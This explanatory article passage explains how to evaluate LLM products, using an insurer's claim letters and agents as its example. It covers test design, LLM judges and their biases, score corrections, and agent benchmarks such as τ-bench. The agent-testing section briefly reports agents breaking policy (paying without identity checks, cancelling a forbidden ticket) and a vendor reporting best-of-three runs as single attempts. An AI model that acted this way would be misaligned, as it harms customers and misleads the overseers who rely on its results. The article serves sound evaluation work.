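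If both prompts handled the same 400 claims, the insurer can ignore the claims that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose both prompts failed on eight claims, only the old one failed on twelve and only the new one failed on two. If the prompts were equally good, each of those 14 differences would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. The evidence for the new prompt is therefore much stronger. Since the assistant's output varies between runs, running each claim several times would help show whether the differences are stable.

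A paired comparison can work with very few cases if a change affects most of them. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), researchers had successive versions of automated essay graders rescore the same 20 essays, which revealed four of the five scoring shifts they had found. But comparing 20 claim letters would reveal little about a change that affects only one letter in fifty.

### Keeping the test honest

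A team that repeatedly adjusts a prompt to improve its score will partly adapt the prompt to the letters in the test. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts that all have a true error rate of 5%, and grades 100 letters for each. If the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one prompt will have two errors or fewer. The team would probably choose that prompt and report an error rate of 2% or less. Using the same letters for every prompt makes a lucky result less likely, but doesn't remove the problem.

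A company can avoid this by holding some cases back. The insurer could develop its prompts on 300 letters and keep another 400 unseen until it has to decide on a release. Letters about the same claim must all go into the same set, or the team will have seen part of the final test. If the assistant fails the final test and the team uses those 400 letters to repair it, the letters become development material and the team needs new ones for the next decision. With 10,000 letters a month, the insurer has plenty of claims to choose from, so the main burden is the 33 hours of grading.

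Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, show that a development score can mislead. They had AI agents build systems that turn questions into database queries for a large company. The company required at least 60% accuracy on a public benchmark, allowed invalid queries (ones that fail to compile) on at most 10 of 100 real questions, and limited response time. Only two of the eight systems met all three requirements. One system that failed scored 76% on the public benchmark but produced 13 invalid queries, and another scored 67.5% but produced 23.

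The real questions revealed a problem that the benchmark had missed, but 100 questions are too few to enforce a 10% limit precisely. The system with 13 failures has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 21%, so its true failure rate might be acceptable. A human engineer's system had only six failures, but its interval extends to 12.6%, which is above the 10% limit. Of the four systems that exceeded the limit in the test, only the one with 23 failures was clearly too unreliable. A valid query can also return the wrong answer.

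When a company has too few real cases, it can have a model write some. *AI Evals* recommends first choosing how the cases should differ. The insurer's cases might differ in the type of claim, the reason for refusal and the customer's circumstances. A person writes about 20 combinations of these, a model adds more, and in a separate step the model turns each combination into a realistic case. This produces more variety than asking the model directly for test cases.

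Synthetic cases are useful for a new type of policy that has no claims yet, or for unusual combinations such as a death during a dispute over cover. But they can't show how often a fault occurs in real use, and the models that generate them often miss the peculiarities of legal and medical documents. A real claim file may contain contradictory emails and badly scanned receipts that an invented one lacks. The insurer should replace synthetic cases with real ones as soon as it can.

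Real cases become outdated too. If the insurer changes its policy wording, some reference answers will be wrong, and a test set built in summer may contain no claims for frozen pipes. *AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 new traces in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and running tests less often, or dropping them, if they keep passing. Tests that cost little to run are still worth keeping, because even an easy one can catch an old fault that returns. When the test set changes, old and new scores are not comparable unless the insurer also runs the previous version of the assistant on the new set.

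A test can also become too easy to show progress. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review software company that was initially unimpressed by the model Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests allowed only one attempt at each coding task and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work. A new set of tests made the improvement much clearer.

### Do successful teams need all this?

Some very successful products began with little formal testing. Anthropic concedes that teams can get "surprisingly far" with manual testing, their own use of the product and intuition. It began developing its coding agent, Claude Code, by making rapid changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. In July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison reported that the Claude Code team still gives new features to Anthropic's employees first and releases only those that people keep using. A smaller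 company might reasonably ask why it should spend weeks grading examples if the team behind one of the most widely used AI products works this way.

But Claude Code's team is in an unusually good position to rely on its own use. Its developers are programmers who use the product every day, so they notice many faults themselves, and they can run the code to see if it works. The insurer's staff don't receive its letters, and a customer may not realise that a refusal is wrong. Continued use also shows only that people find a feature worthwhile, not that it is correct. An insurer's handlers might keep using an assistant that saves them time even if it occasionally misstates the policy.

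Claude Code's team also added tests later, first for narrow qualities such as concise answers and correct file edits, and then for harder ones such as avoiding unnecessarily complicated code. Critical changes to the product still get a manual review. Teams whose intuition failed are less likely to give talks about it, so the successful examples make intuition look more reliable than it is.

The guides disagree about when to write tests. Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. *AI Evals* generally advises against this, because nobody can predict all the ways a language model will fail, but makes an exception for clear requirements such as never mentioning a competitor. The insurer can follow both. It already knows that the amount must be right and that certain letters need a signature, so it can test for these from the first day. But it will have to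 read some letters to learn how a refusal can confuse a customer.

A practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that an evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". If handlers check every draft, a few dozen examples and their impressions may be enough to improve the assistant. The insurer needs the random sample and the confidence limit if it wants to send letters that nobody has read.

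## When can a language model grade another model's work?

The insurer's handlers need 33 hours to grade 400 letters. A model judge could grade all 10,000 letters a month for much less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports costs of $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts from five current language models. Claim files would cost more to grade because they are longer than the paper's test questions. How accurate the verdicts need to be depends on what the insurer uses them for. A judge can be too inaccurate to measure the assistant's error rate and still be good at picking out the letters a handler should read.

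### How to build a judge

A model judge is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt that contains the work to grade, the criteria and the format the judge should answer in. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) includes a typical prompt for exam questions. It contains the question and another model's reasoning but leaves out that model's final answer, so the judge has to assess the reasoning itself. The judge first works through the problem, then answers "Yes" or "No" in a fixed format that a program can read.

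The insurer's prompt would contain the claim file, the policy, the draft letter and one yes-or-no question from its rubric, such as whether a refusal cites the clause it is based on. It makes sense to ask for the reasoning before the verdict because a model writes one token at a time, so the verdict can build on the analysis only if it comes afterwards.

A judge can also compare two answers to the same input and pick the better one. The insurer could use this to choose between two prompts, but not to decide on a release, because the better of two letters may still be wrong.

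A newer alternative is the typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, a typical language-model judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much as a typed decision model and took six times as long. But a typed decision model gives no explanation to a handler who wants to know why a letter failed.

### Biases

When a model compares two answers, their order shouldn't affect its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers and counted how many verdicts changed, subtracting the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. Two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100, while five from 2026 changed at most 6. Some typed decision models did much worse than the 2026 judges, changing up to 24. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes this bias but doubles the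 cost.

Soumik (2026) found almost no order bias in *Judging the Judges*, even in GPT-4o, one of the two older judges that did badly in the other test. This is probably because Soumik gave the judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie, which is easier than choosing between two different answers of similar quality.

The effect of an answer's length depends on which model is judging. When one answer was nearly three times as long as the other but no better, Llama 3.3 preferred the longer one 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Newer judges seem to penalise padding. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, padding the better answer changed more than 5% of verdicts for every 2026 language-model judge.

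Formatting had a bigger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. Four of the five strongly preferred answers with headings, bullet points and bold type to the same content in plain prose, choosing the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose it only 57% of the time. The gap is large, although two people are a tiny sample.

Tone can also affect a model's grading. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%, and Lukassen and colleagues found that tone affected the 2026 language-model judges similarly. An older model wrote these versions and may also have made the answers less clear, so part of the drop may be due to worse answers rather than tone.

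The evidence on whether judges favour their own family of models is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, found that they tended to score their own outputs higher. Soumik found no consistent pattern across families, and *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found no systematic self-preference on four medical tasks. Using a judge from another supplier is a simple precaution, but it does not address bias from tone or formatting.

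Soumik gave Claude Sonnet 4 a rubric, had it reason step by step and showed it the answers in both orders. Together, these changes raised its agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, but the highest agreement for any judge was still only 71%.

Most of these measurements come from comparisons, but the insurer mainly wants to grade one letter at a time. Order can't affect those grades, though tone and formatting might. To check, the insurer can take letters its handlers have passed, change only the tone or layout, and count how many of the model's verdicts change.

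### Agreement with experts

Model judges agree with experts most often on narrow questions. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 specific rubric items, although all the graded answers came from one model. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) split each case into legal issues and checked whether an answer covered each one and reached the right conclusion. Strong models agreed well with Korean lawyers on these questions, but weaker open models did not.

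Agreement with experts varies much more on broader judgments. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which model judges agreed with medical experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement also depends heavily on the choice of expert. One judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51% of the time.

The best judge also varies by task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Claude agreed with physicians on 82% of scores in one task, compared with 77% agreement among the physicians themselves. But no general-purpose model matched physicians on all five tasks. On one set of cases, GPT-5's scores averaged 59%, while physicians' scores averaged 74%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria,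 and combining judges helped little. The insurer should therefore test its judge separately on each criterion.

There is less evidence from law. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, and the correlation between their scores and the model judge's ranged from 0.45 for facts to 0.77 for the verdict. On a yes-or-no style prediction, kappa was 0.45, which the paper calls "substantial", though on the usual scale that label starts at 0.61. Kappa can also be low because the task is one on which experts disagree. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), experts rated how satisfied the parties would be, and their kappa with each other was only 0.34. The models did about as well.

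Model judges can also be too lenient. When GPT-4o marked AI-written papers for a Polish legal exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), it gave every paper a higher mark than the examining committee and overlooked many of the weaknesses the committee found. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might well notice more.

A single agreement figure would be a poor way for the insurer to choose a judge. If 95% of the insurer's letters are good, a judge that passes every letter would agree with the handlers 95% of the time but catch none of the bad ones. A judge that passes 90% of the good letters and fails 70% of the bad ones would agree with them only 89% of the time.

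### Correcting the raw score

The insurer instead needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good letters it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad letters it fails. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use these two numbers to work out the assistant's true accuracy from the judge's raw score, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

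Let θ be the true share of good letters, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good letters and, by mistake, a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones. The expected raw score is therefore:

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the judge's expected pass rate is 0.6θ + 0.3. If 95% of the letters are good, the judge passes 87%. If only 50% are good, it passes 60%. The raw score equals the true accuracy only at 75%, and is too low above that point and too high below it.

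Solving for θ gives the correction:

estimated θ = (raw score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A raw score of 87% becomes (0.87 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 95%, the correct value. The formula works only if q₀ + q₁ is greater than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance.

In practice, the insurer has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, which is a set of letters that both the handlers and the judge have graded. If the judge grades n other letters and passes a share r of them, and the calibration set contains m₁ good letters and m₀ bad ones, an approximate 95% confidence interval for θ is:

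θ ± 1.96 × √[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The first term under the root is the uncertainty in the raw score, and it shrinks as the judge grades more letters. The other two come from not knowing the specificity and sensitivity exactly, and only more human grading reduces them. The division at the end widens the interval for a poor judge. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples. In their simulations, their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the raw score alone almost never did.

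### The cost of calibration

Suppose the insurer wants to know the assistant's accuracy to within 2 percentage points, and the true figure is 95%. Even if the judge grades an unlimited number of letters and the insurer already knows the specificity exactly, the calibration set must contain about 2,170 good letters:

m₁ = 0.95² × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / (0.02 × 0.6))² ≈ 2,170

If the insurer has to estimate the specificity too and draws the calibration set at random, it needs about 2,560 letters. If handlers simply graded a random sample and ignored the judge, they would need only about 456:

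0.95 × 0.05 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 456

So the automated method takes more than five times as much human grading. This is because the judge wrongly fails nearly twice as many good letters as there are bad letters, and any small error in estimating that rate shifts the result. If the insurer estimated the sensitivity at 91% instead of 90%, it would correct a raw score of 87% to 93.4% instead of 95%.

The correction works better when the graded model's true accuracy is closer to 50%. Lee and colleagues derive when it beats direct human grading with the same number of human labels, assuming the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both are 90%, the correction beats human grading when true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. If both are below about 85%, it never does. For the correction to help at a true accuracy of 95%, both would need to be about 96%.

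Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to beat human grading, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to estimate how often people preferred GPT-4's answers. A judge is therefore more likely to help with an easy question about which of two products is better than with a hard question about whether a nearly perfect product is good enough.

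A correction based on too little data can also make a judge's rankings less accurate. Lee and colleagues had judges rank six models and checked whether the whole ranking matched people's votes. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the correction raised the share of correct rankings from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, it lowered the share from 86% to 46%, because the noise from the small calibration set outweighed the benefit of the correction. With four times as many calibration cases, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too.

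### A more economical correction

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human grades with many from a judge. The judge grades every letter, and handlers grade a random sample. The insurer then adjusts the judge's overall score by the average difference between the handlers and the judge on that sample.

For example, suppose the judge passes 87% of all letters. In a random sample of 400, it passes 88% and the handlers pass 95%. The judge is 7 points too strict on the sample, so the estimate for all letters is 87 + 7 = 94%.

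This gives the judge more influence than it may deserve. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the handlers' result and uses the judge only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimated θ = handlers' score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the other letters − judge's score on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. For the insurer's judge, the best weight is about 0.25, so the estimate is 95% − 0.25 × 1 point, or about 94.8%. A worse judge would get a smaller weight, so it could make the estimate only slightly worse.

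Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with a large random calibration sample, even basic prediction-powered inference (PPI) is more precise than the older correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels for only about 40 to 50 cases at a time. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the older correction, whose intervals therefore ruled out almost nothing.

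For the insurer's example, with a true accuracy of 95%, a margin of 2 points and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Letters handlers must grade | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers only | 456 | 38 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 2,560 | 213 |
| PPI++ | 387 | 32 |

PPI++ saves six hours, which may not justify building a judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The judge is worth using above 0.4, because the human grades then count for about one and a half times as many, but not below 0.2. The insurer's judge scores about 0.15, so by this rule it isn't worth using.

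Arawjo also warns against adjusting a judge's prompt on the same letters later used to correct its score. The judge would do unusually well on those letters, so the correction would be too small.

### When the letters change

Lee and colleagues defend the older correction on the grounds that real data change. Suppose a storm doubles the share of bad letters from 5% to 10%, and the insurer still uses last month's calibration set. The judge's raw score falls from 87% to 84%. The older correction gives the correct rate, (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 90%. Basic prediction-powered inference adds last month's 8-point difference and gives 92%. PPI++ is further off, at about 94%, because it relies mainly on last month's human grades.

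Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration cases are a random sample of the same data and leave changes over time to future work. So their proof and the objection from Lee and colleagues are both correct, but under different assumptions.

The older correction also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change after a storm. If the new letters contain unfamiliar errors and the judge catches only 50% of the bad ones, the raw score is 86% and the corrected score is 93%, while the true figure is 90%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could cause this kind of failure.

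The insurer can avoid most of the problem by having handlers grade a new random sample each month and using PPI++. The older correction is more useful to a company that can't get new human grades, provided it has good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed.

### Comparing two versions

The same assumption causes trouble when a company changes its product. Suppose the insurer has calibrated its judge on letters from the old prompt and wants to test a new prompt without grading more letters by hand. Fiedler tested this shortcut on two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He calibrated the judges on Qwen's answers only.

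In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval, 19 to 49). A company relying on this estimate would have confidently chosen the worse model.

The judge accepted about 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The calibration set contained no answers from Gemma, so the correction counted the extra rejections as Gemma's mistakes. It then divided the raw gap of 12.7 points by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which was about 0.38 for Qwen, and this nearly tripled the gap.

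Calibrating on both models' answers helped in biology. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 15 points was three times the true gap because the judge was too poor at the subject. In mathematics, the judge was better and the two models were almost tied. PPI++ came within about a point of the true gap, while the shared calibration still put Gemma 9 points behind. The judge had accepted about 89% of Gemma's correct answers and 95% of Qwen's, which was enough to distort the comparison even though q₀ + q₁ did not clearly differ between the two models.

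The insurer could easily run into this. Suppose both prompts produce 95% good letters, but the new prompt's letters have a warmer tone, and the judge passes only 85% of the good ones instead of 90%. With the old calibration, the new prompt would appear to produce only 87% good letters. Handlers should therefore grade some letters from each version before the insurer trusts the comparison.

This is still necessary when the judge and handlers agree closely. Arawjo simulated comparisons of equally good systems and counted how often the judges' raw scores showed a statistically significant difference. In one setting with a kappa of 0.81, this happened about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With ratings on a scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system is statistically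 significant.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The judge measures the error rate poorly, but it can still save the insurer a lot of time. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 draft letters are wrong. The insurer sends every letter the judge passes, so handlers review only the ones it fails.

The judge fails 350 of the 500 bad letters and 950 of the 9,500 good ones. Handlers spend about 108 hours checking these 1,300 letters and 70 hours rewriting the bad ones. The other 150 bad letters go out and lead to 300 hours of work. The total is about 478 hours, compared with 1,000 hours if the insurer sends everything unchecked and 933 if handlers review everything.

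The insurer doesn't need to know the judge's error rates precisely to make this choice. If the judge caught only 30% of the bad letters instead of 70%, the total would be about 822 hours, still the lowest of the three. With the original judge, this arrangement saves time when about 0.7% to 13% of the drafts are wrong. Below that range, sending everything takes less time, and above it, reviewing everything does.

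However, nearly three quarters of the letters the judge fails are good, so handlers may get used to false alarms and start approving failed letters too quickly. The calculation does not include this effect.

The insurer could send handlers the letters the judge is least certain about, instead of relying on a pass or fail. Typed decision models are convenient for this because they return probabilities, and a low probability is a useful warning that a verdict may be unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues tested how often an irrelevant change, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer, reversed a verdict. In most of their tests, it reversed 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9.

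A judge model's verdict can be unreliable even when its confidence is high. Changing the tone of the better answer, or adding an invented citation to it, reversed even confident verdicts. A judge may have had good reason to distrust the invented citations, but the result should still worry an insurer whose refusals have to cite policy clauses. Models can also be badly overconfident. On one set of questions, a model called Solar Decide was 90% confident on average but right only 67% of the time.

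Ordinary language models have a similar weakness. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that strong model judges agreed with a panel nearly as well as individual physicians did, but seldom abstained. A system that refers cases to people only when such a judge abstains will refer very few.

Adding a second judge may not help much, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which other language models repeated about 96% of one typed decision model's most confident wrong answers. If both judges approved a bad letter, it would reach the customer without further review.

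The insurer can find these errors only if handlers also read some of the letters the judge confidently passes. In the example above, 1.7% of the passed letters are wrong, so a random sample of 400 would contain about seven wrong ones. If all seven have the same fault, such as a missing policy amendment, the insurer can send every letter about an amended policy to a handler, whatever the judge's verdict.

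## How can AI agents that take many steps be tested?

Suppose the insurer wants its assistant to settle simple claims instead of only writing letters about them. The agent would ask the customer for missing details, look up the policy, decide what it covers, calculate the amount, order the payment and send the letter. This agent's work is harder to test than a letter, partly because errors compound. If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A ten-step task would succeed about 90% of the time if each step had a 99% chance of success, but only about 60% of the time if each had a 95% chance.

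The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices a failed search and tries again. But it helps explain why most deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

An agent's actions also change real systems. A handler can throw away a bad draft, but recovering a payment takes work. If the insurer tested the agent on live systems, the agent would pay out real money, and each run would change the records used in the next.

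An agent can get the right result in a forbidden way. It might pay the correct amount without confirming the customer's identity, and a grader that checks only the payment would pass it.

### Test copies and simulated users

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in two simulated businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop's database has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The shop's agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.

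A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who is described in the instructions as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money.

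The simulated customer's instructions must allow only one correct outcome. If they don't mention a payment method, for example, the customer may choose a different card each time, and the agent will fail for doing what the customer asked. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each of the shop's tasks more than 40 times and examining every task with a low success rate.

The insurer could build something similar from a copy of its claims database with the names changed, and a payment tool that records each payment order without paying it. It should also make this test system fail occasionally. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest deliberately causing tool errors and measuring how often the agent recovers, either by trying again or by explaining the problem to the user.

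Simulated customers make mistakes too. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to different models, regularly runs the airline tasks from a successor to τ-bench. According to its *τ²-Bench* page, the simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too early, reveals its hidden instructions or keeps a stuck agent talking until the run reaches its 200-step limit. Replacing the model that plays the customer also changes the scores. The insurer should therefore use the same simulated customer for every version of its agent, and read the failed conversations to check whether the agent or the simulated customer caused the failure.

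### Grading the result or the route

τ-bench grades the final state. A program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the database that the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contain certain facts, such as the two amounts Mei Davis could save. This is quick and objective, and it lets the agent choose its own route. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a passing run may still have broken the policy, for instance by processing a return before the customer confirmed it.

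Final-state grading is especially weak when the correct action is to do nothing. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a ticket, which the policy doesn't allow. The agent should refuse, but an agent that refuses every request or transfers every customer to a human also passes, because it leaves the database unchanged. Checks on the agent's messages can be too strict. In another task, the program looks for "23553", so an agent that correctly gives the savings as $23,552.50 fails.

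The alternative is to grade the steps the agent took. In *T1-Bench* (2026), an agent passes only if it makes every tool call in a reference solution with the right parameters and gets the same outputs. For the insurer, this would catch a skipped identity check. But it would also fail an agent that found the right policy by the customer's name when the reference solution used the policy number.

A compromise is to specify only the parts of the path that matter. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes ToolSandbox, a benchmark that checks whether the agent reached certain milestones and avoided forbidden events. The insurer could require the agent to confirm the customer's identity before paying, and forbid it from paying twice or opening another customer's file. The agent could do everything else in any order. This is probably the best choice for most companies, because they can take the checks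 from their existing rules.

Agents can break rules often enough to change a test's result. In *XFlow* (2026), an agent built on a small model completed 56.1% of the telecom tasks in a later version of τ-bench, but it followed the rules in only 77.2% of runs. *XFlow* multiplies the two figures to get a combined score of 43.3%. This equals the share of runs in which the agent did both only if it broke rules equally often whether or not it completed the task. The real share could be anywhere from 33% to 56%, so it is better to count the runs in which the agent did both.

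Forbidden events also need their own threshold. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most of an agent's failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent that settles 90% of claims correctly and passes the rest to a handler may be more useful to the insurer than one that settles 95% correctly and sometimes pays the wrong person.

### Success once or every time

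An agent that completes a task once may fail at the next attempt. OpenRouter saw GPT-4o mini refuse the forbidden ticket cancellation in one run, then cancel the ticket and promise a refund in another. Two measures describe repeated attempts, and their names are easy to confuse:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed

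pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can generate several programs, test them and keep one that works. It suits jobs where someone can recognise a success and discard the failures. An insurer can't pay a claim eight times and keep the best payment, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service and similar work.

Both measures are averages over tasks, so they depend on how the failures are spread. These three agents all succeed 90% of the time on average:

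| Success rate on individual tasks | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | nearly 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | nearly 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The first pass^8 is 0.9⁸ and the second is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2.

If 10,000 claims had the same mix of tasks, each of these agents would get about 1,000 wrong. For claims drawn at random, the chance that eight different customers all get the right result is also the same for all three agents, at 43%. pass^8 doesn't measure that chance, but it adds information about where the failures are. The insurer could find the type of claim that the third agent always gets wrong and send it to handlers, but the first agent might fail on any claim, so the insurer would have to check them all or improve the agent.

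To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues run each task n times and count the c successes. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, only 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain no failure, so the estimate for that task is 20%. If the true success rate is 90%, this is lower than the correct value of 0.9⁸, or 43%. But other tasks with the same true rate will have ten successes out of ten and an estimate of 100%, and the average over many such tasks approaches 43%.

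In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. This was widely and correctly seen as a sign of unreliability. But if its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed a fair number of tasks nearly every time.

Some papers confuse pass@k with pass^k. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) defines pass@k as the probability of k consecutive successes and reports that GPT-4-based agents fell from 60% at pass@1 to 25% at pass@8. Under the usual definition, pass@k can't fall as k rises, because extra attempts can't make it less likely that at least one succeeds. A reported pass@k that does fall is really pass^k.

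A company can also make an agent look better by reporting its best attempts as if they were single ones. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) corrects such an error in an earlier report by Leni, the company that makes the agent in the study. Leni had reported 77.6% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, but part of that score came from the best of three runs. The agent scored 75.2% with one attempt per question and 83.0% when the best of all its runs was counted.

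### Scores on τ-bench's successors

Scores on the successors to τ-bench vary greatly by subject. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard, with 99.3% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where the simulated customer also has tools to use. In the worst case, where failures are spread evenly over the tasks, its pass^8 would be about 94.5%.

On the airline tasks, the highest score on OpenRouter's leaderboard on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, for GPT-5.1. That average reveals little about consistency, because an agent that averages 80% could have a pass^8 anywhere from 17% to 80%. Of the 141 entries, 66 score between 72% and 80%, and GLM 5.3 Flash, which costs less than a cent per task, is only about four points behind the leader. OpenRouter attributes the remaining failures to the difficulty of following policies with many steps, but the closeness of the scores may mean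 that faults in the simulated customer and the exact-text checks are keeping good agents from scoring higher.

The newest version, τ³-bench, has much harder tasks. Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, created it with a simulated bank that has 698 internal documents. To resolve a disputed transaction, an agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement in March 2026, the best model completed about 25% of the banking tasks. Giving it exactly the right documents raised this only to 40%, so finding the documents was not the main problem. The best score had later risen to about 37%, based on a Sierra post that puts the remaining room for improvement at about 63 percentage points. An insurer's claims work resembles the banking tasks more than the telecom ones, because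 the rules are spread over many documents.

### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The Princeton University group tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with 20% probability. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its work.

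One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four and fails in one. Counting an agent that always fails as consistent is useful because an insurer can plan around failures that it can predict.

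Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rising accuracy. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA. Agents generally coped well with broken tools, but some still gave different results when a request was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better on average, but on GAIA it had become no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Newer models also broke rules less often, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

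How far agents' reliability lags behind their accuracy depends on how reliability is scored. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85. The most accurate agent's gap to a perfect score is about 76% smaller on accuracy, but only about 52% smaller on reliability. Reliability therefore lags, but it also had less room to improve, partly because the score gives credit for consistent failure. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another with 66.5% accuracy scored only 0.69. Progress would probably look larger under pass^k, which counts only successes.

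The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. It is still good evidence that a company can't infer consistency from a high average. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without review. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to the insurer's handlers, but it would be unacceptable if nobody checked its payments.

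### Catching errors between steps

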